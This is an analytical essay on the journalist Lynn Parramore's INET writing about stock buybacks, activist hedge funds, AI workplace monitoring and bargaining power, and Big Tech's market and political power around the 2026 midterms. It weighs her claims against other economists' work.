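# Lynn Parramore on AI, corporate power and concentration in Big Tech

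## Parramore, INET and the earlier writing on corporate power

Lynn Parramore, a cultural historian and journalist who writes about economics for general readers, is a senior research analyst at the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), which funds and publishes economics critical of the mainstream. Parramore's recent articles include a series on artificial intelligence and American workers, and a November 2026 piece on the midterm elections and Big Tech (the largest technology companies, chiefly Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft). The concern behind them is who controls large companies and who gets the money they make. Parramore was already writing about this by 2021, before the current interest in AI.

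### Career and method

Parramore earned a doctorate at New York University and started out in cultural history. The Chronicle of Higher Education named Parramore's first book, *Reading the Sphinx*, a notable scholarly book for 2008, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Lynn Parramore*. Parramore turned to economics with the financial crisis. From 2009 to 2011 Parramore was a media fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, and helped found its blog, New Deal 2.0, and a site called Recessionwire. In 2012 Parramore took up a journalism fellowship at the news site AlterNet. Parramore also edited *How the Occupy Movement Is Changing America*, a book on the 2011 protests against inequality and the banks.

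Parramore is also director of special projects at INET, a job that People Managing People's *Lynn Parramore* describes as turning complex economic research into accessible narratives. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's own profile, *Lynn Parramore*, puts more weight on how "collective narratives and moral assumptions shape economic life and power." Parramore's articles tend to open with something the reader may have noticed and then turn to an expert. Parramore (2023), *Private Equity is Out of Control and Looting America*, starts with a favourite New York restaurant that had become dirty and short of staff after an investment firm bought the chain. Parramore then interviews Brendan Ballou, a federal prosecutor with a book on the subject, in question-and-answer form.

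The method makes economics readable, but it can make it unclear who is claiming what. In the 2021 article on hedge funds, much of the analysis and all five proposed reforms come from the economist William Lazonick. Parramore puts the material into plain English and adds villains and memorable details, such as one financier's albino peacocks.

George Soros, who made a fortune running a hedge fund, founded INET in 2009 with Jim Balsillie, then co-head of the company that made the BlackBerry, and the venture capitalist William Janeway. Soros pledged $50 million to start it. Hedge fund money is a slightly awkward source of funding for an institute whose writers attack hedge funds, but it doesn't affect whether their criticisms are right. The founders thought the 2008 crisis had discredited an economics that trusted financial markets too much. INET's staff still describe themselves as people "who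 challenge conventional wisdom."

The most relevant conventional wisdom here is shareholder primacy, the doctrine that managers should run a company for its shareholders. Its defenders usually argue that shareholders have the strongest reason to want the company well run, because they get only what is left after workers, lenders and suppliers receive what their contracts guarantee. Lazonick objects that most shareholders bought their shares from other shareholders and never gave the company any money, so they have no special claim to profits that employees and taxpayers helped to create.

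### Some terms

Political economy is the study of how economic and political power shape each other. A political economist might ask whether a bank's campaign donations affected the rules on its lending. Market power is a firm's ability to set prices or terms without losing its business to competitors, with monopoly as the extreme case. An app store's owner has market power if developers have no other way to reach a phone's users and so must accept a higher commission.

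Monopsony power, the equivalent on the hiring side, is an employer's ability to pay workers less than a competitive labour market would require because they have few alternatives. The only hospital in a rural county can use it to hold down nurses' wages. Monopsony power weakens the nurses' bargaining power, which is the ability of workers or employers to win a larger share of what they produce together. Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the industry they are meant to control, as when an aviation authority lets manufacturers write their own safety tests.

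### The argument about stock buybacks

A stock buyback is a company's purchase of its own shares, which tends to raise their price. Parramore discussed buybacks in the spring of 2021 on CounterSpin, the radio programme of the media watchdog FAIR. The topic that week was climate change, and the producers announced a conversation about how hedge funds obstruct the changes that companies need to make. INET reposted the announcement as *Lynn Parramore appeared on CounterSpin to discuss her INET article*.

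A writer at the liberal site Daily Kos then summarized the interview, and INET posted the summary as *Daily Kos features Lynn Parramore's interview on CounterSpin*. The writer said that the Reagan administration loosened the rules on buybacks in 1982, and that buybacks push up the share price, so shareholders profit when they sell, but use up money that could have gone to research, new investment or higher wages. Parramore gave much the same account that spring to the radio host Scott Harris, in *Hedge Funds Disrupt Corporate Research & Development Needed to Combat Climate Change*, but dated the trouble only to "the 1980s."

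Before 1982, a company that bought its own shares on the open market risked being charged with manipulating the price. That year the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, adopted Rule 10b-18, which shields a company from that charge if its purchases stay within certain limits, chiefly a quarter of the average daily trading in its shares. This hardly restricts a very large company. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Where Did You Go, Vice President Joe*, Lazonick calls the rule "a license to loot" and notes that the limit can come to hundreds of millions of dollars a day.

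In a *Fact Sheet* on taxing buybacks, the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform puts buybacks at about 2 percent of large companies' profits before the rule change and more than half of their income between 2009 and 2018. The timing fits the argument but does not isolate the rule's effect, because executive pay was also shifting towards shares and stock options over the same decades, which gave managers their own reason to care about the share price.

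Parramore (2021), in *Meet the "New Koch Brothers"*, the article behind both interviews, describes how "activist" hedge funds put pressure on companies. A fund buys a small stake in a company and lines up the votes of other investors. It then writes to the chief executive demanding a higher share price. If the chief executive refuses, a public campaign or a fight over board seats follows. One quick way to comply is to buy back shares with the company's cash or borrowed money.

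Parramore told Harris that with fewer shares left, each one is worth more, but that doesn't necessarily follow. Suppose a company has 100 shares at $10 each, a business worth $800 that earns $80 a year, and $200 of idle cash. It spends the $200 on 20 shares, leaving a business worth $800 and 80 shares, still worth $10 each. Earnings per share rise from 80 cents to a dollar, though total earnings are unchanged. If investors keep paying 12.5 times earnings, the price rises to $12.50. So the gain depends on how investors react, and it may be justified if they had feared that managers would waste the cash. Parramore calls what happens next "pump and dump." The phrase usually refers to the fraud of spreading false claims about a share and then selling it, but the trades in the article are legal.

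Money spent on buybacks could have paid for research, factories or better staff. Parramore saw this as a public problem because the Biden administration was about to ask the same companies to build its clean energy programme.

Parramore tests the argument on three companies, and Apple best fits the first half. Starting in 2013, Carl Icahn bought about 1 percent of the company for $3.6 billion and pressed for a $150 billion buyback. Apple bought back a record amount of its shares in 2014 and 2015, and Icahn left in 2016 with a gain of $2 billion. Apple fits the second half less well. Lazonick says that Apple could have been making electric cars instead. But Apple worked on a car for about ten years while buying back shares on a scale no company had matched, and it gave up in 2024 for reasons other than a lack of cash.

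Nelson Peltz's firm Trian took a $2.4 billion stake in General Electric in 2015 and pushed for cost cuts and bigger buybacks. (Parramore gives the stake as 0.09 percent of GE's shares, which must be a slip, since that would value GE at about $2.7 trillion.) GE spent $22 billion on buybacks in 2016. The share price then collapsed and Peltz lost a lot of money. This is good evidence that buybacks can be a terrible use of funds, but it gives little support to the idea that they reliably enrich activists. GE had also been among the heaviest buyers of its own stock for two decades before Peltz arrived.

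It is similarly unclear who was responsible at Intel. Daniel Loeb's fund bought into the company in 2020, but Intel had already spent $11 billion on buybacks in 2018 and $15 billion in 2019. Parramore suggests that its executives were trying to keep activists away, which is plausible but hard to check. Intel was also investing about $15 billion a year in plant and equipment while buying back shares. Still, it was falling behind in chip manufacturing, and the buyback money might have helped. Parramore says only that "perhaps" its executives had been distracted.

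### The reply, and what bears on it

Economists who defend buybacks point out that when a mature company has more money than good projects and buys back shares, the sellers can invest the cash in a younger company that is short of funds. *Baby Got Buybacks* (Vanek Smith, 2018), an episode of the NPR programme The Indicator, features one economist who holds this view and another who thinks buybacks hold back the economy. American companies were then on course to spend more than a trillion dollars on buybacks in a year.

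Lazonick and Parramore answer that money moves easily between companies, but the ability to make advanced chips or wind turbines does not, because it depends on teams that took decades to build. An investor who receives cash from Intel cannot use it to buy the same ability elsewhere. If that is right, taking money out of such a company does lasting damage even when the money is invested well elsewhere. The argument is strongest for firms with rare skills and good projects in hand, and weak for firms that have run out of ideas.

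Lazonick's figures are the critics' main evidence. They cover 474 large American companies, which spent $5.7 trillion on buybacks from 2012 to 2021, according to Naked Capitalism's reprint of *The Scourge of Corporate Financialization* (2023). The original, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, puts buybacks at 55 percent of net income and dividends at another 41 percent. For the 14 drug companies in the group, buybacks and dividends together came to 110 percent of net income, which is hard to reconcile with their trade association's argument that high prices pay for future medicines.

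These numbers show that the sums are enormous, but they are weaker evidence about research and wages than they seem, because accountants subtract both when calculating net income. A company can pay out 96 percent of its net income in the same year that it raises everyone's salary and doubles its laboratory budget. The sample also leaves out most of the young firms that are supposed to receive the money, because Lazonick chose companies that were in the S&P 500 in January 2022 and had been publicly traded for the whole decade. To decide between the two sides, researchers would have to track where the cash goes after shareholders sell their shares, and compare similar companies that did and did not buy back shares.

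Roosevelt Institute staff want to end stock buybacks, but they accept in *Stock Buybacks Are a Key Example of Extractive Corporate Power* that doing so would not by itself make companies invest or raise pay. Companies might instead keep the money in the bank or pay it out as dividends.

The arguments from business are not much more conclusive. When the SEC proposed stricter disclosure of buybacks, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, complained that the regulator had not explicitly shown that the rules would help efficiency, competition or the raising of capital. That is a fair objection to the disclosure rules, but it doesn't settle whether buybacks deprive research of money. The fund managers Bleiberg and Tobin note in *Share Buybacks on the Rise* that a US tax on buybacks took effect at the start of 2023, but at 1 percent the tax is too small to show what a ban would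 do.

### From hedge funds to hamburgers

Parramore shows the same suspicion of finance when writing about industries outside technology. On 25 October 2026 INET published Parramore's *Wall Street is Coming for Your Burger*. According to INET's summary, Wall Street has moved on from department stores, newspapers and hospitals to burger chains, where the pursuit of higher profits makes food more expensive and worse, makes conditions harder for staff and sometimes ruins the business.

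This is broadly the 2021 argument that people with a financial claim on a company take out more than it can afford. But buybacks do not appear in the summary, and the damage now reaches customers as well as workers. The summary is closer to the 2023 interview about private equity, the business of buying whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, to sell them later at a profit. There too Parramore told readers to look out for rising prices and worsening service as signs that a business had changed hands.

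The argument is harder to make for burger chains than for hospitals, because customers can easily eat elsewhere. An owner with little market power who charges more for a worse burger will lose customers and hurt their own investment, which limits how long they can keep doing it. This protects staff less, because they bear the cost cutting in the meantime and may lose their jobs if the chain fails.

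One of the financiers from 2021 was back in the news that same week. ABC News' *Struggling burger chain Wendy's gets buyout offer from activist investor Nelson Peltz* (2026) reported his offer on 28 October, and Wendy's shares opened 15 percent higher. In 2021 Parramore had accused Peltz, who then chaired the Wendy's board and owned 12.4 percent of the company, of profiting from low pay in its restaurants and unsafe conditions for farmworkers. But Wendy's is not an example of pump and dump, because five years later Peltz was trying to buy the company rather than sell his stake.

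### Technology companies in 2021

In the March 2021 article, Parramore presents Apple and Intel as victims of financiers, who have kept these organisations' rare talents from useful work. She treats Apple's huge profits as a resource that the country could be using, but does not discuss where they come from or whether market power has anything to do with them. She does not mention AI either. Concentration comes up only once, when Lazonick worries that Intel's decline could leave Taiwan with almost complete control of America's chip supply, and the concern there is more about geopolitics than about prices or wages.

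Lazonick therefore wants companies that take part in a government climate programme to give up open-market buybacks and put representatives of workers and taxpayers on their boards. He also wants limits on hedge funds' use of other investors' votes, executive pay that rewards new technology instead of the share price, and checks on where subsidies go. Parramore, speaking to Harris, asked for somewhat less. A company would have to stop buybacks, accept oversight, and perhaps seat workers or members of the public on its board, but only for the length of its government contract. Both proposals would change how very large companies such as Apple and Intel spend their money, with the government as a partner, but would not reduce the companies' size.

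## The series on AI and the American worker

The Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) started the series "AI and the Future of the American Worker" on 21 April 2026 and had added four more articles by the end of September, according to its *Archive*. Parramore wrote at least the first and the last. She had covered the subject before in *How Shareholder Value Fixation Turns AI and Robotics into a Recipe for Failure*, an interview in which Lazonick told her that companies devoted to their shareholders would use any new technology to enrich those shareholders rather than to help workers. The series also covers how employers watch their staff, how AI affects household bills, and what children need before they can learn.

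### Bosses that never look away

*What Does it Mean to Work Under Algorithmic Eyes?* (Parramore, 2026) begins with an office worker who nudges the mouse to avoid looking idle. Critics call the software behind this "bossware." Some of it records what employees do, down to idle minutes and bathroom breaks, and some makes decisions about employees. Parramore is most troubled by judgments that people cannot see or answer. For example, a product called Aware scans workplace messages for signs of low engagement or "risk behavior" and sends its assessments to managers. Workers never learn how it reached those assessments. Other products are supposed to detect emotions from faces and posture, but researchers doubt that they can. Parramore adds that these products are more likely to misread women, older staff, neurodiverse people and people of colour.

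She cites an experiment in which people did the same task while either a human or an "AI Technology Feed" watched them. Those watched by the AI felt more stressed and less creative, even when the feedback was identical. The experiment separates the effect of the watcher from the effect of the criticism, but it cannot show how people feel after years of the software. Katharina Klug, a business psychologist Parramore quotes, says only that monitoring "could" sap motivation if employees don't know what their employer collects. So some of the harm may come from secrecy, which is easier to fix than surveillance itself.

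Monitoring can also affect pay. Parramore cites a Washington Center for Equitable Growth report on 500 AI vendors, which warns that employers may pay people differently for largely the same work, and that workers may not be able to predict their income. A survey of vendors is good evidence of what employers can buy, but not of how many use these products to set wages.

In the article, Parramore makes the philosophical claim that workers have a "right to indeterminacy," because much of a job consists of judgment calls, recovery from bad days and learning, which leave few usable traces in data. She accepts that employers will measure work and that AI will stay in the workplace, but she wants limits on what employers may conclude from the measurements and how much weight they may give them. A court seems unlikely to enforce a right to indeterminacy, but her practical demands are more ordinary.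 She wants unions to make employers disclose their monitoring tools, restrict the use of algorithmic scores in discipline and pay, and have a person review automated decisions.

Parramore contrasts the patchy American rules with the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to document AI systems used in hiring, firing and pay, test them for bias and keep a human involved. The EU has since postponed these duties until at least December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The delay lends some support to her view that workers cannot rely on legislation alone.

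### How AI can weaken bargaining power

An employer who cannot see how hard people work has to give them a reason to try, often a wage they would hate to lose. Constant monitoring makes that wage less necessary. It can also take away the advantage workers have from knowing how a job is done in practice. Parramore describes "task mining" software, which records how employees use their computers so that the company can find work to speed up or automate.

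The threat of replacement can hold down pay even if nobody loses a job. Employers who might replace a worker with AI risk less by refusing a raise, and it doesn't much matter whether the AI is good enough as long as the worker believes it is. Parramore touches on this when she writes that monitoring helps a firm judge whether it can do without someone. Thomas Ferguson, INET's research director, tells her that industry analysts privately suggest employees try AI tools in their own time and not tell their employers what they learn. If many people follow that advice, companies will be slow to find out what AI is good for. Ferguson therefore expects AI to spread more easily in northern Europe, where workers have stronger protection.

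Employers can also split a skilled job into simpler tasks, give the hardest to AI and hire lower-paid people for the rest. Parramore comes close to describing this when she calls task mining "Taylorism for the 21st century," a reference to Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who timed factory workers and broke their jobs into prescribed steps. But she is discussing surveillance there and does not argue that AI lets companies replace skilled staff with less skilled ones. She says more about unions. Some companies use AI to look for signs of organising, and she thinks individual scores encourage people to compete with their own data instead of comparing conditions with their colleagues.

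An invented example, which is not Parramore's, shows how a worker could become more productive and still earn less. Suppose that:

wage = fallback income + worker's share × (output − fallback income)

Output is the value the worker produces in an hour. Fallback income is what they could get by leaving, from another job or unemployment benefit. The worker's share is the fraction of the difference between the two that they can win in bargaining. If output is $60, fallback income is $20 and the worker's share is one half, the wage is $40.

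Suppose AI raises output to $80. If nothing else changes, the wage rises to $50. But if AI also makes the worker easier to replace, so that the fallback drops to $10 and the worker's share to a quarter, the wage is $10 plus a quarter of $70, or $27.50. The worker then produces a third more than before but earns almost a third less, while the employer's part grows from $20 an hour to $52.50.

The wage falls mainly because the worker's share falls. If only the fallback fell, the wage would be $45, which is still higher than before AI. If only the share fell, it would be $35. Even with the lower fallback, the worker earns more than before unless the share drops below about 43 percent. Parramore's argument therefore requires AI to weaken workers enough to cancel out their part of the gain in output, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

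### Shareholders again

In August INET returned to Lazonick's criticism of shareholder primacy with a two-part article. *The AI Boom Runs on an Even More Dangerous Machine (Part 1)* starts from a chart of labour's and capital's shares of American national income, which Ferguson made with Servaas Storm and Jie Chen. Ferguson expected workers' share to have fallen most in the 1980s or after 2002, when Chinese imports surged. He also found an unexpected drop in 1999, near the height of the dot-com boom, which he attributes to companies' growing devotion to their share price.

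That would be an important finding, because Lazonick's figures on buybacks do not by themselves show that buybacks reduce pay. But a single one-year drop is weak evidence. Buybacks had been taking a growing share of large companies' profits since the 1980s, and it isn't obvious why such a long rise would cause a sudden drop in 1999.

The most striking case is Boeing, which spent about $43 billion on buybacks between 2013 and early 2019. It was still buying its own shares in March 2019, months after the first 737 MAX crash and days before the second. The crashes killed 346 people. Lazonick believes Boeing neglected the staff and systems it needed to build safer aircraft. The article hardly mentions AI until the end, where it predicts that companies will pass the gains from AI to shareholders in the same way. According to INET's summary in *Technology & Innovation*, the second part of the series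 contrasts Silicon Valley's promise of abundance with a corporate system "built for extraction."

This account fits well with the one about monitoring, because pressure from shareholders gives managers a motive to hold down wages and bossware gives them a means. It fits less well with Fortune's (2026) report that investment in the United States is booming while workers' share of income keeps shrinking. If that report is right, getting companies to invest more would not be enough to help workers, and much would depend on what they invested in and who could claim the returns.

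### Bills and schools

INET's May instalment, *AI is Hungry for Power and You are Footing the Bill*, is about living costs. According to the summary, AI promises efficiency in offices, but the system that fuels it makes life more expensive for workers. Someone whose wage stays the same while their electricity bill rises is worse off, even if AI never affects their job. How much worse off depends partly on how regulators divide the cost of new power lines and generators between data centres and households.

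Parramore's 30 September article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Everyone's Asking the Wrong Questions About AI and Education*, returns to childhood. According to its summary, people keep discussing what AI does in the classroom when it is "even more pressing" to ask whether children have the security to learn at all, and the future workforce needs people who are healthy and stable and can imagine "a life beyond survival." Parramore had written on a similar theme in February, when the health researcher Steven H. Woolf told her in a two-part interview that making Americans healthier would take economic policies that help working- and middle-class families.

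Parramore has a good point about priorities. An excellent AI tutor will not do much for a child who is hungry or keeps changing schools, and a government that buys the tutor and ignores the hunger has probably wasted its money. But teachers still have to decide whether pupils may use a chatbot to write essays, and making families more secure would not answer that question. The title is therefore too strong in calling such questions "wrong," and the summary's milder claim is easier to defend.

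The two subjects are also connected. If parents lose their jobs or earn less because of AI, it affects their children's security even if their schools don't use it. Security also matters when those children look for work, because people who cannot afford a month without wages usually have to accept the first offer.

### Is the problem power or technology?

Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close links to unions, would agree with Parramore about the remedy. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), they argue that technology has had little to do with slow wage growth. They blame policy decisions that weakened unions, let the federal minimum wage lose value and changed the priorities of macroeconomic policy. Technology shows up in economic statistics mainly as higher productivity, and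 past productivity growth has not coincided with higher unemployment or inequality.

Bivens and Zipperer reason that laws, institutions and norms can make a large difference to wage inequality if employers have a lot of power over pay. If employers have little, competition largely sets wages, and technology becomes the main driver of inequality by changing which skills are in demand. Their case is therefore stronger where monopsony power is common, as with the rural hospital that can underpay its nurses.

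They accept that employers can use AI to control wages and the pace of work, but they see the imbalance of power as the underlying problem. *A People-First Vision for the Future of Work in the Age of AI*, a Brookings commentary, makes the same argument. It describes more surveillance and less autonomy at work, but notes that union membership and workers' bargaining power began to decline decades ago, a trend AI may speed up.

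The weakness in this position is that technology can change the balance of power. Bivens and Zipperer treat workers' bargaining power largely as the result of policy, but Parramore's examples suggest that an employer with good enough software could reduce it without a change in the law. Past productivity growth is also only a rough guide to AI, since few earlier machines could do so many kinds of office work or monitor the people doing it.

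Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, put more weight on the kind of AI that companies build. In a summary for the Hamilton Project, *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), they define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable." A tool that helps nurses interpret scans, for example, might let them take on work that used to need a doctor, while a tool that interprets the scans without them would not. But the first tool might also make doctors' expertise less valuable, so whether it counts as pro-worker depends on which workers one considers.

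The three economists expect companies to build too little of this kind of AI because the incentives of developers and employers do not match what would be best for society, earlier choices make it hard to change direction, and the industry has what they call a "pervasive pro-automation ideology." They consider nine policy directions, including tax reform, antitrust enforcement and intellectual property protection for workers' expertise. If employees had some legal claim to the records that task mining creates of how they do their jobs, a company might have to pay them before using those records to automate their work.

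Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto (2026) combine the two positions in *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*. They describe the rush to adopt AI as a series of deliberate economic decisions rather than the natural course of progress, and they want research that helps workers organise and bargain over it. Parramore's view is close to theirs. She says AI tools can be useful when workers have plenty of say in how employers apply them, but she writes more about stopping harmful uses than about designing tools that make people more skilled. This is a gap, because a union has little to bargain with once the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job. Good design is not enough either, since the worker in the invented example who ends up on $27.50 is using a tool that makes them more productive.

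### Jobs and wages so far

AI has not yet put large numbers of Americans out of work. In August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced a revised version of the employment study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that used more data than the original. The announcement's headline began "No Widespread Displacement" but also included the finding that the gap for young workers had widened to 19 percent.

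*The AI Mirror* (2026) explains that the researchers compared employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI with what it would have been if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed jobs. The 19 percent shortfall doesn't mean that 19 percent of these young workers lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown by a quarter, for example, a 19 percent shortfall would leave employment in the exposed ones about where it started. The researchers call the results early and descriptive, and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Other things could have contributed, such as a hiring slump in industries that happen to use a lot of AI.

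*Research on AI and the Labor Market Is Still in the First Inning*, a review of recent research for Brookings, finds that the evidence on current effects is inconclusive and that it is too early to claim harm to particular groups. Still, a gap that keeps widening is harder to dismiss than one that appears once, and a widening gap is what one would expect if companies were giving AI the work they used to give beginners.

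Employers' announcements are a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. Meta laid off 8,000 people in May 2026 and attributed the layoffs to a shift to AI, according to a later Brookings paper on AI and the workforce. The paper also reports a suspicion that some technology companies are "AI washing," or blaming AI for layoffs that were really caused by overhiring. Either way, the remaining workers hear that AI can replace them, which may make them less likely to ask for raises.

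INET's writers disagree about how real the threat is. In *Russell's Teapot*, Storm (2026) rejects the forecast of a "white-collar bloodbath" because AI makes errors and creates security risks, so companies need people to supervise it and fix the problems it causes. That argument gets weaker as the tools improve. A more durable reason for optimism is that new kinds of work appear. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that about 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. That change took 78 years, however, so it offers little reassurance to graduates looking for work now.

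The evidence on pay is more limited. Workers' falling share of national income is consistent with Parramore's argument, but that share can fall even while wages rise, if profits rise faster. Ferguson's chart also shows declines long before generative AI. Equitable Growth (2026) reviewed the research in May and concluded that AI's overall effect will depend on the balance of benefits and harms across tasks, places and groups of people, and that workers might not share in the gains unless governments act.

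None of these employment figures directly tests Parramore's claims about power at work. A company could use AI to watch its staff more closely, make them work faster and refuse them raises without laying anyone off, so it would not show up in a count of lost jobs. A better test would track pay, workload and staff turnover at similar workplaces before and after they adopt monitoring software, and check whether unionized workers do better.

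## Big Tech's market power and the 2026 midterm elections

On 9 November 2026, six days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, INET published Parramore's *Big Tech's Political Headache and the Fight for America's Future*. According to INET's summary, the midterms "exposed a growing disenchantment with Silicon Valley's vision of the future." The summary raises the question of whether Democrats will challenge the industry or "just offer it a more politically palatable way forward," but does not predict which they will choose or propose remedies.

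In 2021 Parramore presented Apple and Intel as victims of hedge funds. Here the technology industry is the powerful party, and the doubt is whether politicians will stand up to it. That doubt matters most if the industry already has too much power, which depends on the claims that AI adds to the largest firms' market power and that those firms can turn market power into political power. Neither claim is explicit in the summary, but other writers have argued for both.

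### How AI can add to market power

The economist Cecilia Rikap argues in *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, a 2024 report for the British think tank Common Wealth, that a large company can control a smaller one without owning it, mainly through the cloud, the business of renting out computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 65 percent of the world cloud market in 2023. A start-up that cannot afford a data centre has to rent from a company of this kind. If it sells its product through Amazon's cloud marketplace, it pays a fee on each sale and needs Amazon's approval to change its prices, which takes one to three months.

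The same three companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023. Some of that money returns to the investors. Microsoft, for example, made part of its investment in OpenAI as credit for its own cloud. Microsoft also got ChatGPT's technology months before the public did and built it into its software ahead of rivals. A company with hundreds of millions of customers can offer them a new product immediately, while a start-up has to find customers first.

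Common Wealth's report is less convincing on data. Rikap writes that AI services improve as they process more of their customers' data, but models do not automatically learn from use, and many business contracts forbid the provider from training on what customers enter. GitHub is a better example, because Microsoft bought the code-sharing site in 2018 and later used the code there to train its programming assistant.

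Companies can also gain market power by giving software away. Google lets phone makers use Android for free, then charges developers who sell through its app store. Meta released its Llama models for free, but a company with more than 700 million users needs a separate licence.

Rikap's figures on voting rights complicate Parramore's earlier account of shareholders. At the end of 2023, Google's founders held about 6 percent of the shares in its parent company, Alphabet, but 51.5 percent of the votes, because most of their shares carry ten votes each. Meta has a similar arrangement. A hedge fund cannot outvote founders who have a majority, so the kind of campaign Parramore described at Apple and General Electric would fail at Alphabet. Alphabet still spent about $62 billion on buybacks in 2024, though no activist could have forced it to.

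### The challengers

The best evidence against the first claim is that OpenAI and Anthropic, founded in 2015 and 2021, now lead in AI alongside Google, and neither is usually counted as Big Tech. If the largest companies' market power were as secure as their critics fear, they should not have lost so much of their newest market to younger companies.

*Artificial Power*, a report by the AI Now Institute, a group critical of the industry, argues that AI still concentrates power in Big Tech. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI as companies that had looked like challengers in 2023. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, and Stability AI has fallen far behind, but OpenAI and Anthropic have done better than almost anyone expected.

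AI developers such as Anthropic still depend on large companies for computing and capital. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that Anthropic lost $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the company's filing to sell shares to the public. A net loss can include accounting charges that use no cash, so Anthropic may have spent far less than that. But it needs a great deal of outside money, and two of its main backers, Amazon and Google, also supply its computing.

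Rikap called OpenAI a "satellite" of Microsoft, which was more accurate in 2023 than it is now. OpenAI has since signed large computing contracts with other suppliers, including Amazon. A lab is in a stronger position when it can choose between suppliers, even if most of the money still goes to a few large firms. Going public would also make Anthropic less dependent on Big Tech for investment, though not for data centres.

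Cheap Chinese models limit what American labs can charge. Anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run the model wherever they like. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have adopted such models, according to a congressional report described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026).

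But it may not hurt the cloud companies. In a 2025 briefing for Common Wealth, *Heads I Win, Tails I Win*, Rikap argues that they benefit from the Chinese models too. A customer who pays nothing for a model still needs computers to run it on, and cheaper models may lead people to use more computing. In *From Open Internet to Open Intelligence* (2026), the former telecoms regulator Wheeler likewise sees AI consolidating around a few dominant firms. The first claim therefore seems more plausible for computing than for the models themselves. Even in computing, three large companies compete for customers, and each one's power over them depends on how hard it is to switch.

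### Kurz on technology and monopoly

In *The Market Power of Technology* (2023), Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz argues that a successful innovation gives its owner market power, at first with the help of patents and trade secrets. The owner can then make that power last by improving the product and buying potential rivals. A better technology may eventually displace the leader, but the new technology's owner can then make its own power last in the same way. On this view, the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic might change who has market power without reducing how much of it there is.

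Kurz estimates the value of market power by subtracting the capital a company uses from what investors think the company is worth. A company with $100 billion of capital and a market value of $500 billion has $400 billion of what Kurz calls surplus wealth. But investors also pay for staff skills, software and hopes of future growth. AI companies are an extreme case because even one that has never made a profit can have an enormous surplus by this measure.

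This theory is Kurz's, not Parramore's. In her 2021 article, Parramore wrote about who takes the profits out of large companies, while Kurz asks why those profits are so large. The answer affects the remedy, because if Apple's profits come from market power, making it invest them instead of buying back shares could leave customers paying just as much.

Kurz proposes a tax on monopoly profits. In principle, such a tax need not raise prices. Suppose a company makes a monopoly profit of $100 million if it charges $10 for its product, and $90 million if it charges $12. With a 40 percent tax, it would keep $60 million at the lower price and $54 million at the higher one, so it would still charge $10.

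Tax officials would have to separate monopoly profit from an ordinary return on capital and from the reward for taking a risk. That would be especially hard in AI, where investors accept many failures in the hope that one company will do extremely well. Taxing the winner heavily without compensating the losers could discourage investment in new competitors. The tax would also leave the company's market power in place, although the government could use the revenue to help the people harmed by that power.

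### From market power to politics

Companies can seek political influence through lobbying. Tech Oversight Project's *$653 million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists*, a newsletter from a group that campaigns against Big Tech, puts the industry's lobbying at $200,000 a day, or about $73 million a year. This is very little for companies of this size. So a firm needs size but not a monopoly to lobby on this scale, and Kurz's tax would probably not reduce lobbying much.

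Another campaign group, Issue One, tracks this spending every quarter and blames it for the defeat of bills to hold social media companies accountable. That is plausible, but most bills in Congress fail anyway, so the defeats do not show how much the lobbying achieved.

Campaign money is the second route. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* (2026). A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) adds that technology companies paid for most of Trump's new White House ballroom and that the administration then dropped investigations into them. The timing looks bad, but an administration that dislikes regulation might have dropped the investigations anyway.

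The government may also protect the industry because the economy depends on it. Meta, Amazon and the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom produced 60 percent of the S&P 500's returns in 2025, according to AI Now Institute's *Is the AI Bubble Too Big to Fail?*. A fall in AI shares would reduce many people's retirement savings, which politicians may want to prevent even without lobbying. But the industry's dependence on government purchases can also give the government leverage. The Apollo programme bought the chips that made Silicon Valley possible, according to an American Prospect essay reposted by the Economic Security Project. The Pentagon now buys AI, and as an important customer it can set conditions.

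### What the midterms showed

The AI industry did not do as well in the November midterms as its spending might suggest. Its main super PAC, Leading the Future, began in 2025 with more than $100 million from Brockman, the investor Ron Conway and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. By October it had gone a quarter without reporting a new donation, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). Two campaigners write in *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms* (In These Times) that the PAC pulled back weeks before the vote because of concern that its support would hurt candidates.

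*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, while groups that favour AI safety rules won widely. One defeat in a landslide is weak evidence about the power of money, but the group's retreat is stronger evidence because it suggests that its strategists thought their help had become a burden.

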